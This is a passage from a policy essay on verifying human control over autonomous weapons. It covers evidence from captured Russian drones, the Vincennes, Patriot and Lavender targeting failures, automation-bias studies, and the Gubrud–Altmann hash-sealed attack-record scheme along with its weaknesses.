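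The Ukrainian evidence about the drones' computers has some outside support. In early July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed the chip in the Molniya. Times reporters have since photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia has confirmed from the pictures that they are Jetson Orins. The code matters more, and the public still depends on what Ukrainian experts say they read in it.

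Ukraine's behaviour suggests that it believes its own account. According to Tom's Hardware, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The government would have little reason to disguise the tanks if it had invented the target list for propaganda. But its examiners could still be wrong, so outsiders need a way to check their work.

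Checking a captured weapon begins with chain of custody, a record of who has held an object since its discovery and what they did to it. A part that appeared on a Ukrainian auction site in the spring of 2026 had almost no such record. The seller wanted 3,200 dollars for the device, which was said to come from a downed Shahed. Militarnyi's *Shahed Gets Anti-Radiation Seeker* (2026) described it as a radar-homing head. According to UNN's *A Russian Shahed drone was found to contain a component*, other analysts thought its markings matched an antenna for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and they saw no mechanism for guiding a drone. An examiner with the rest of the drone could have followed the cables to see whether the device fed the steering. The later official report of radar seekers on Shaheds makes it more plausible that the part was a radar-homing head, but it doesn't identify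 the part in the auction.

Software needs even more care, because someone can change a file without leaving physical marks. The Molniya's files were unencrypted, which let Ukraine read them but would also make them easier to alter. Whoever recovers a drone could photograph the module in place, copy its memory before anyone switches it on, and publish a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the file changes. A second laboratory in a neutral country could then confirm that it was reading the same file. This would not rule out tampering before the first copy, but finding the same software in several drones that different units recovered in different weeks would make such tampering much less likely.

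### From a captured weapon to a particular attack

Wreckage is most useful for establishing what a weapon could do. The wreckage of the late V2U and the July Molniya gives good grounds to think that these drones could select a target by themselves. The MS001 wreckage leaves that question open, and the early V2U wreckage supports the possibility but doesn't rule out a pilot.

Examining a captured drone can establish how it was used when its parts allow only one possibility. If the drone had no way to receive commands, and its mission file named an area and a type of target but no individual object, then software must have picked whatever it attacked. If the drone had both a modem and search software, either an operator or the software could have picked the target. The examiner then needs a log from the drone that made the attack, showing whether a command arrived before the dive. Most successful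 attacks destroy that drone. The published accounts of the V2U and the Molniya describe images, code and parts, but no such log.

A captured drone provides only fragmentary evidence about the quality of a person's judgement. A Molniya's memory may show that someone entered a petrol station in a city as its destination, but it won't show whether that person had asked who sheltered near the station or knew that the drone had trouble clearing tall buildings.

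## Attacks that a person approved without adequate judgement

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Rogers, decided to fire. He had told his superior that he would do so if the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited until it was about 12 miles away before turning the firing key. His action would have met any rule that required only a human decision, but he believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

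### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded the radar's measurements and the buttons many operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony, in places second by second, for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

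The recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with an identifying code, replied only in a mode that civilian aircraft use. The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the same climb, and two of them concluded from the transponder's replies that the plane was a pilgrimage flight.

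One operator on the Vincennes announced a military code that Iranian F-14s used, and most of his colleagues accepted that the aircraft was an F-14. In the 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another operator reported that it was descending. The ship's report after the attack put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots. According to the recordings, it was above 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots.

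Fogarty traced the false code to a setting on the operator's equipment. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but his receiver stayed set to pick up replies from around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The air force also used that airport, and a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

The reports of a descent were harder to explain. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are certain that an F-14 is attacking unconsciously distort information that does not fit. Fogarty also considered that the operator might simply have read out distances that others took for heights, or mixed up the two figures on his screen.

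*The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the US Naval Postgraduate School's archive, examines whether the crew confused the airliner's track number with another aircraft's. The ship first labelled the airliner 4474, but that number soon belonged to a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away. Fogarty's timeline shows that one operator called up the friendly aircraft's track for five seconds, about two minutes before the attack. That aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 the ship later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between the ships, but someone could still have looked up the old number.

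Several people had a chance to catch the error. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console, but passed on the reports of a descent without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Another officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised his hand to show that he had heard. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

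The superior who agreed to the attack had no live data of his own and knew only what the crew of the Vincennes told him, so he could not check their account against a second source.

It is debatable whether the captain himself judged badly. He had less than four minutes to decide while fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft was heading towards him and did not answer repeated warnings. Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had, but added that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, because so much else pointed to a threat. They had the same recordings and testimony, but could not establish what had led the captain to fire.

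The attack by the Vincennes met some of Article 36's requirements for meaningful control, but not all. A person took a positive action to start the attack, and a chain of command could answer for it. But the captain lacked adequate information about the target, although accurate information was available a few feet away.

### The Tornado that a Patriot battery took for a missile

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their computers. Fifteen years later, the computer of an American Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, misclassified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew believed the computer and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

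The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. As it began to descend, the Patriot's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they replied to a signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see in the cockpit.

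The inquiry criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as too broad. They were based on missiles from all over the world, so a friendly aircraft coming in to land could match them. Criteria based on the known threat from Iraq would have been much tighter.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it meant that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters, not that the missile was choosing its own target.

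The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Much of the fault lay in earlier decisions by other people about the computer's criteria, the rules and the training. A soldier did authorise the launch, so an investigator who checked only that would have missed these earlier decisions. Even before the accident, anyone with access to the training programme could have seen that it rewarded speed and trust. US policy on autonomous weapons accordingly treats operator training as part of a weapon's approval.

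### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not launch or guide anything and a person has to approve each attack. It is relevant here because some of those approvals were allegedly close to automatic.

The allegation comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to an excerpt in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, it relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used such systems in the war. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just making sure that he was male, before authorising the bombing. That check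 might reveal that a woman had been recommended by mistake, but it could not show whether a man was a fighter or a civilian.

The Israeli military (IDF) replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that the people in it were not confirmed targets. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm.

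A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, contradicts part of this reply. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing address or phone number. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

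The Post's sources described a wider range of approvals. Checking a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the IDF began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

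*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, citing the Post's article. The article only partly supports this. Three minutes is much longer than 20 seconds, but the article also describes attacks with no confirmation and checks that covered only the target's sex. The accounts may also come from different units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders.

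The IDF's reply does not settle the matter either, because it describes what analysts are supposed to do, and officers may skip independent checks that a directive requires. The length of the final approval is not enough to show whether a target was properly reviewed. Twenty seconds could be reasonable if two analysts had already spent a day checking the file. The allegation is serious because, according to the source, those seconds were often the only human scrutiny a target received.

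Senior officers may have been unable to judge how much scrutiny a recommendation needed. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. One official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, but seldom in soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

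Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, based on the researchers' statistical model.

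Differences in skill may explain part of the gap. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice questions right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the experiment cannot show whether their training was the cause.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. That trust would be sensible if the description were true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the label alone influenced the cadets. The Patriot's crew had received similar reassurance from their own army.

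An earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. It suggested that people who know a little about AI can be more inclined to trust it too far than people who know nothing, and that judgement improves only with more knowledge. Reliable machines may make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

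These figures can't be treated as error rates for real attacks. The cadets were not tired or under fire, and they earned a small course credit for taking part. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who works through a list from Lavender sees the machine's answer first, which may make it harder to form an independent opinion.

People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. The US inquiry does not support this. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. The crew ignored accurate measurements from Aegis, not an identification of the aircraft.

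An army could look for automation bias in its own records by checking how often its officers reject a recommendation. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, an officer who catches half the errors rejects at least 50, while one who approves everything rejects none. Outsiders see only the attacks that went ahead, so they cannot count the rejections.

### Does a fast campaign mean hasty approvals?

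The pace of a bombing campaign is easier to observe. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, and American forces used Maven, a system that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the two countries hit far more targets per day at the start than in any of their other recent campaigns. In the first days of the bombing of Gaza in 2023, Israel hit around half as many.

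*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that "the final decision is always made by a human". If the number of attacks in a given period is known, dividing the period by that number seems to show how long those people had to decide on each attack.

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports the highest rate, about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or 75 an hour. If ten people had shared the approvals equally, each would have handled 7.5 an hour, or one every eight minutes. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* give totals for longer periods, and the time per approval depends heavily on which figure is used. The table assumes ten approvers working around the clock.

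| Published figure | Source | Average per hour | Time for each approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 in 12 hours, US and Israel | NDTV | 75 | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, US | Bloomberg | 42 | 14 minutes |
| 5,500 strikes in 11 days, US | Harding | 21 | 29 minutes |
| Over 13,000 targets by 9 April, US | Vision of Humanity | 13 | 45 minutes |

The figures also count different things. NDTV's headline refers to strikes, but its text says about 900 missiles hit targets. If each target took three missiles, there were 300 targets, and ten approvers would have had 24 minutes for each.

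The number of approvers is also a guess. At the highest rate, two approvers would each have 96 seconds per attack, and fifty would each have 40 minutes. Staffing in earlier wars is a poor guide because, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps that used Maven before 2026 needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell of over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

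Officers may also have finished much of the work before the bombing began. The IDF said it had spent "thousands of hours" with the American military building a bank of targets, according to Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*. If officers had already approved 700 of the 900 attacks, ten approvers would have had 36 minutes for each of the remaining 200. But people may move into a building after an officer approves it as a target. Article 36 asks for judgement while the information is still current, so an attack in March could fail that test even if an officer had taken ample time to approve it in January.

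A calculation of this kind can also make hasty approvals look careful. The historian Adam Raz told the Post that Israel hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing of Gaza. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the unit that produced targets, working around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any time and every target came from that unit, each target could have had an average of 50 minutes of one person's attention. Yet insiders described attacks in the same war that nobody had checked properly, which the average would hide because it doesn't show how people divided their time.

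A high tempo of attacks would be strong evidence of inadequate judgement only if outsiders knew the maximum number of approvers and the earliest time they could have seen the targets. Outsiders might know both if an army with only a handful of officers who could approve attacks hit hundreds of lorries within minutes of the lorries appearing. In an ordinary air campaign, a high tempo is a reason to ask for the approval records.

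### How the failures came to light

The first public account of the Vincennes attack was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Pentagon had said the aircraft was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. This was close to what the crew believed. Interviews with the crew alone might have confirmed the Pentagon's account, because several of them had heard the same false reports and remembered them as fact. One recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, a height it passed through as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

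The ship's own recordings exposed the mistake. A courier took them to a Navy laboratory, which signed for them and copied them. But the system kept no usable record of what the captain and his air-defence adviser did at their consoles, so the investigators had to rely on testimony for what the two men had looked at. The recordings also belonged to the navy that had fired the missiles. Another government might have kept them secret or altered them, a problem that proposals for tamper-evident attack records are meant to solve.

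In the Patriot case, an inquiry with access to both sides uncovered the failure. The British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, as well as statements from American and British witnesses. The Ministry of Defence said that they could not have established what happened so accurately without the US Army's help. Even though the two countries were close allies, the inquiry's results took a year to appear. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee gives difficulty in getting American technical data in a compatible format as one of the reasons. An enemy investigating the loss of its own aircraft could have expected far less cooperation.

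The evidence about Lavender came from insiders. Describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel, so many of the Post's sources spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check which attack approvals they saw. Their accounts are good evidence that some officers approved attacks after very little checking, but they cannot establish how often this happened. Records of when analysts opened each file and what they consulted could establish that, if the IDF kept such records and let someone else examine them.

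In one of the deadliest American attacks on Iran, a cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly review every target" but that it is unclear whether AI contributed to this strike. The number of attacks that day cannot show whether an officer examined the target properly, but the target file might if it recorded what the officer knew about the building and when.

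## The Gubrud and Altmann proposal for sealed attack records

Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, proposed a scheme for sealed attack records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group unrelated to the ICRC. A state would keep the recordings of its own attacks, as the US Navy kept those from the Vincennes, but could not alter them unnoticed.

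Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty that would require a responsible person to choose every target of a remotely operated weapon and to decide on every attack. The state would make and keep a sealed record of each attack, and an international organisation would hold a short code that reveals any later change to the record. The organisation could ask to see the record months afterwards.

### Why they gave up on inspecting weapons in advance

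The easiest ban to check would cover all armed vehicles without a crew. Altmann points out that inspectors could then look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give up these weapons soon. If remotely operated weapons stay legal, an inspector who finds a bomb bay cannot tell from it whether a person or software will pick the targets.

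Reading the software would not solve this. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive, and a clean result could be out of date within hours, because once the inspectors had left, the owner could upload a version that lets the weapon attack on its own. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that even well-documented software is hard to interpret and that a state might deliberately obscure it.

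Other researchers have proposed ways to deal with changes made after an inspection. Mittelsteadt suggests anti-tamper techniques to protect the software. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes a proposal that African states buying AI-enabled weapons insist on checks at delivery and after every update. A buyer can suspend the contract if the supplier refuses, but a state has no such leverage over its enemy's weapons.

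Gubrud and Altmann propose checking the attack instead of the weapon. Their records are evidence of how a weapon was used, so a drone with a setting that lets it search for targets would pass as long as nobody used that setting. The treaty they propose would also ban developing and possessing fully autonomous weapons, but attack records could not show whether a state had obeyed that ban.

### What happens during an attack

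Suppose the scheme applies to a reusable drone that carries missiles. Its operator, at a console, sees a lorry on the screen and orders an attack.

1. Before the attack, the operator and the commander, who may be the same person, unlock the weapon with physical keys that contain their identity codes.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The record runs from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to attack.
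3. A device on the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.
4. The drone fires. A second glass box, on the drone, stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data about the attack.
5. The glass box on the console immediately sends its hash and time to the one on the drone, which stores them as well.

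The state keeps the full records from the console and the drone in what Altmann calls black boxes. The glass boxes contain only hashes and times.

### How a hash seals a record

A simplified hash function can be worked out by hand. Suppose an attack at 14:03:07 on target number 6 is recorded as the digits 1403076. The function starts with a total of zero. For each digit, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the digit, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new total. The total after the last digit is the code, which for this record is 256. If someone later changes the time to 14:02:07, the code becomes 375. Anyone who noted down 256 at the time of the attack can then tell that the record has changed.

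The toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 997 possible codes. A forger could try one false record after another until one also gave 256. The number of possible codes for a real hash function such as SHA-256 has 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

A hash also hides the contents of a file, as long as nobody can guess them. If outsiders knew that a record consisted only of a time and a target number, they could compute the hash of every combination and see which one matched. They couldn't do this with a minute of video, because there are far too many possible videos to try.

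### Why the console's time has to come first

An order can cause a launch only if the order comes first. If the console's glass box records the order at 14:03:07.2 and the drone's records the launch at 14:03:07.9, the times are consistent with human control. If the drone's box instead records the launch at 14:03:06.8, either the missile was launched before anyone ordered the attack or one of the clocks was wrong. The clocks would have to agree to within a fraction of a second, and Gubrud and Altmann do not explain how to ensure that.

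Timestamps in the right order do not prove that the command caused the launch, because a program on the drone might have been about to fire anyway. The console's hash in the drone's glass box adds some evidence, because it could get there only if the console and the drone were in contact around the time of the attack.

The console's recording would be more informative than the times because it would show when the lorry first appeared on the operator's screen. An outside observer needs to know this to judge whether a reaction was too fast for a person.

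### Collecting the codes and asking for the originals

Inspectors from the treaty organisation would visit the control stations from time to time to download the hashes and check that the glass boxes worked. For more frequent collection, Altmann suggests that each state gather the hashes on a national server, from which the organisation could download them over a secure channel.

The organisation would request an original record only once it no longer mattered to the fighting. Altmann thinks this could take months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation would then run the record through the same hash function. If the result matched the hash it already held, the record would be the one the state had sealed.

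The rule for choosing which records to request has changed. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann wanted the organisation to ask for a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. A year later Gubrud added a possible quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 version includes both random checks and requests prompted by suspicious speed or numbers.

For random checks to work, the state must seal its records before it knows which ones the organisation will choose. Harack, Trager and colleagues make this point about checks on data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report. A state that knew the choice in advance could take care over a hundred records and neglect the rest. They also suggest that weapons could send their hashes automatically, either continuously or in daily or weekly bundles. A state would then have less time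 to invent a record than if it handed over hashes only when inspectors visited.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for nuclear arms control that would also use hashes, in this case to seal declarations about warheads, and would complement other methods of verification. An inspector who doubts a declaration can ask to see the warhead. But an attack is over by the time anyone checks its record, so the inspector has to compare the record with wreckage, videos and witness accounts.

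### Weapons that explode with their own records

Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, along with any glass box on board. For these weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute and store the hashes for both the drone and the console.

Two separate boxes provide much less protection when the drone explodes, because everything the inspectors see then comes from the control station. With a reusable drone, inspectors could also read the drone's own box, so a state faking a record would need to make the console's data and the drone's data agree. Altmann acknowledges that rules for exploding drones still have to be worked out.

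The problem has grown since 2013, when Gubrud and Altmann wrote that armed drones were spreading, especially through their use by the United States. The Reaper and similar aircraft return after an attack, but terminal guidance and search software have spread in the kinds of drone that do not, such as the V2U, the Lancet and the Molniya.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that 2 per cent of the recorded attacks break the rule and the organisation draws 100 records at random. Each record has a 98 per cent chance of being in order, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

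1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The formula assumes a large pool of records. If the pool is small, the chance is slightly higher. Rarer violations need much larger samples.

| Share of recorded attacks that break the rule | Chance of finding at least one in 100 records | Records needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 87 per cent | 149 |
| 0.5 per cent | 39 per cent | 598 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 2,995 |

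These figures also assume that the reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognised only half, the chance in the first row would fall from 87 to 63 per cent. A missing order would be easy to recognise, but reviewers might well disagree about whether an operator had looked at a target carefully enough.

Sampling the records cannot detect attacks that nobody recorded. If a state made 10,000 attacks from registered consoles, all under proper human control, and another 1,000 with unregistered drones that found their own targets, about 9 per cent of its attacks would break the rule. The organisation would find none of these violations even if it read all 10,000 records. It also cannot assume that the unrecorded attacks resemble the others, because a state would leave out the ones it wanted to hide.

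Harack and colleagues point out that a state sharing knowledge under an agreement may need to show both that its information is authentic and that it is complete. A matching hash helps with authenticity, because it shows that the state has not changed the record since sealing it. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and in some fields perhaps impossible, to show that the state has withheld nothing.

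### Unregistered weapons and missing attacks

Gubrud and Altmann would address the problem of secret weapons mostly through measures other than the sealed records. States would have to register all remotely operated weapons and accept visits to the places where they develop, test and store them. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. Gubrud expects national intelligence services to notice any programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

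The argument resembles Nitze's about hidden Soviet missiles. It is strongest for large, expensive systems and weaker for small attack drones, because a few engineers can test the drones' software under cover of permitted work on tracking.

Captured weapons could provide more evidence under such a treaty than without one, because a glass box is easier to find in wreckage than search software. If the treaty required a box on every reusable armed drone, an intact drone without one would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody could read the drone's memory. Investigators could also compare the contents of a captured box with the hashes the organisation already held.

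The register might also expose registered drones that a state had secretly switched to searching for targets. A reusable drone that fired without an order would return with a launch recorded in its glass box but no matching hash from a console. An exploding drone would leave no such trace, but it would be missing from the stock. If a state had registered 500 exploding drones, had 150 left and could show records for 100 attacks, it would have to account for the other 250. Gubrud and Altmann do not describe this check, and it would work badly in a war with heavy jamming, where a state could plausibly say that it had lost those 250 drones on the way to their targets.

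The organisation could also look for missing records by starting from an attack that outsiders know about. If witnesses saw a drone hit a lorry at a certain time and place, the organisation could ask the state for the record. A state with no record might offer one from another attack at about the same time. At 1,000 recorded attacks a day, spread evenly, there would be three or four in any five minutes. The video in the record should reveal the swap if investigators know what the place looks like. Gubrud mentioned in 2014 that the records could be tied to places as well as times, which would make a swap harder.

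### Staged records and people who approve everything

A state could seal a false record. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, warns that a hash is evidence that a document existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but does not show that the assessment in it was valid. The same limit applies to attack records. If a program chose the target and sent the order while a soldier rested his hands on the controls, the film would be misleading even though its hash matched.

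The identity keys do not prevent this, because a soldier can leave a key in the console. *A-Tag* (2026) points out that a valid digital signature does not establish that a person was present when it was made. It proposes a device that signs a file only after a sensor has detected a live person. On a weapons console, such a device would show that someone was present, but not that this person had chosen the target.

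Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They want video of the operator's hands because they hope to create a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

A state would find it hard to invent an entire record, because it would have to seal it within moments of the attack, with pictures of the right target and data that matched the drone's. It could cheat more easily by letting the software propose every target and telling a soldier to approve them all, much as critics say happened with Lavender in Gaza. The record would still be genuine, since it would show a real person giving a real order.

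Gubrud and Altmann proposed a demanding standard for the decision to attack. A commander would need enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and would have to hold fire without that information. The operator might have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the US directive on autonomous weapons for leaving unclear whether an operator who is offered only one target and just says "Go" has selected it.

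Gubrud and Altmann's standard may be too strict for states to accept. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who relies on sensors and processors. If that pilot flew the same mission from a console on the ground, the standard would seem to forbid the pilot to fire.

The records would still be better evidence of judgement than anything outsiders have now. Reviewers could see how long a target was on the screen before the operator attacked and whether anything in the picture suggested civilians. The inquiry into the Vincennes lacked such evidence about the captain. But the records would start just before the choice of target, so they would omit earlier work on a target file and mistakes like the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles.

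### Lost equipment and lost signals

Armies lose drones and control stations in war, and the records may be lost with them. A state could also destroy an awkward record and blame an enemy strike. In either case, the organisation would hold a hash without the original record, so it would know that the record was missing but not whether it had been destroyed deliberately.

Suppose the fighting destroys 5 per cent of all records, and the state also deletes the records of the 2 per cent of attacks that broke the rule. In a sample of 100, about seven originals would be missing instead of five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. None of the three papers by Gubrud and Altmann gives a limit on how many losses the organisation should tolerate. States could reduce the problem by copying each record to a second place soon after the attack, though this would use bandwidth and make the records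 harder to keep secret.

Armies lose drones in even larger numbers, which Kallenborn sees as an opportunity for investigators. These losses are a disadvantage for sealed records, however, because a reusable drone keeps its data on board until it returns. If the enemy shoots the drone down after an attack, the attacking state loses the half of the record stored on the drone, and the enemy may recover it.

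Jamming causes a problem that the three papers do not mention. An operator may pick a lorry on the screen and let tracking software finish the attack after the link fails. The console would have a record of the choice, but with the link down it could not send the record's hash to the drone after the attack. If the drone drops a bomb and flies home, its glass box will hold a record of a launch with no matching hash from a console, as it would after an autonomous attack.

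The organisation could accept the console's record alone in such cases, but then a state could hide autonomous attacks by claiming that the enemy had jammed its drones. If the organisation required a link at the moment of attack, it would in effect forbid drones from tracking targets without a link, even targets a person had picked. Armies that face heavy jamming would probably refuse such a rule. Fibre-optic drones suit the scheme much better because they can send data to the console until they explode.

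### What the records would reveal

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to protect military secrets. The state keeps the recordings, and the organisation requests only a few of them, after a delay. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but a thief would learn from the times stored with them how many attacks a state had made and when, which could be valuable during a war.

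Harack and colleagues offer a way to hide the number of records. A state can build a Merkle tree by hashing each record, combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one code is left. The final code looks the same whether it covers ten records or ten thousand, and the state can later prove that a particular record was among them. But the organisation can't draw a random sample from a pool of unknown size, so the state would have to reveal the number eventually.

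Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack, but their original proposal uses a single hash over the whole record. Nobody could check a partial record against that hash, because blacking out even one face would change the result. A similar method would fix this. If the state hashes the video, the commands and the identities separately, it can hand over the commands, withhold the video and still prove that the commands are unchanged. A state with something to hide would withhold whatever incriminated it, so the treaty would need to specify which parts must always be produced.

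A delay protects some secrets better than others. A year after an attack, the drone's position no longer matters, but the quality of its camera and the way its operators work may matter as much as before. A one-year delay could also end while the war continues, as it would have in Ukraine, where the war has lasted more than four years. Harack and colleagues also warn that human reviewers would learn more about a state's operations, staff and equipment than their task requires. A longer delay would make states more willing to open their records, but it would reduce other states' trust in the results.

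They would prefer a computer to check the records against the rules without letting any person see them. This would be extremely hard, because somebody would first have to translate legal duties into tests that a program can apply. A program could confirm that an order came before a launch, but it could not easily decide whether the people near the lorry were civilians.

### The access the scheme still needs

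The scheme doesn't require anyone to read the weapon's software, but outsiders still need a good deal of access. States must register their remotely operated weapons, fit glass boxes to consoles and reusable weapons, and let inspectors visit to examine the boxes. Altmann considers the cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, and says that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. Harack and colleagues agree that the scheme needs no speculative technology, only some changes to how data flows. But they doubt that weapons operating alone for months could store all their data on board, and storing it at a military base would raise the question of whether it matched what the weapon had recorded.

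The glass box on the drone may be the hardest part to separate from the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann say that it could detect a launch with its own sensor, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. If it relies on the weapon's signal, software that no inspector has read could fire a missile without sending the signal. If it uses its own sensor, the inspectors must know enough about the drone's design to be sure that the missile cannot leave without triggering the sensor, which would mean examining part of the weapon.

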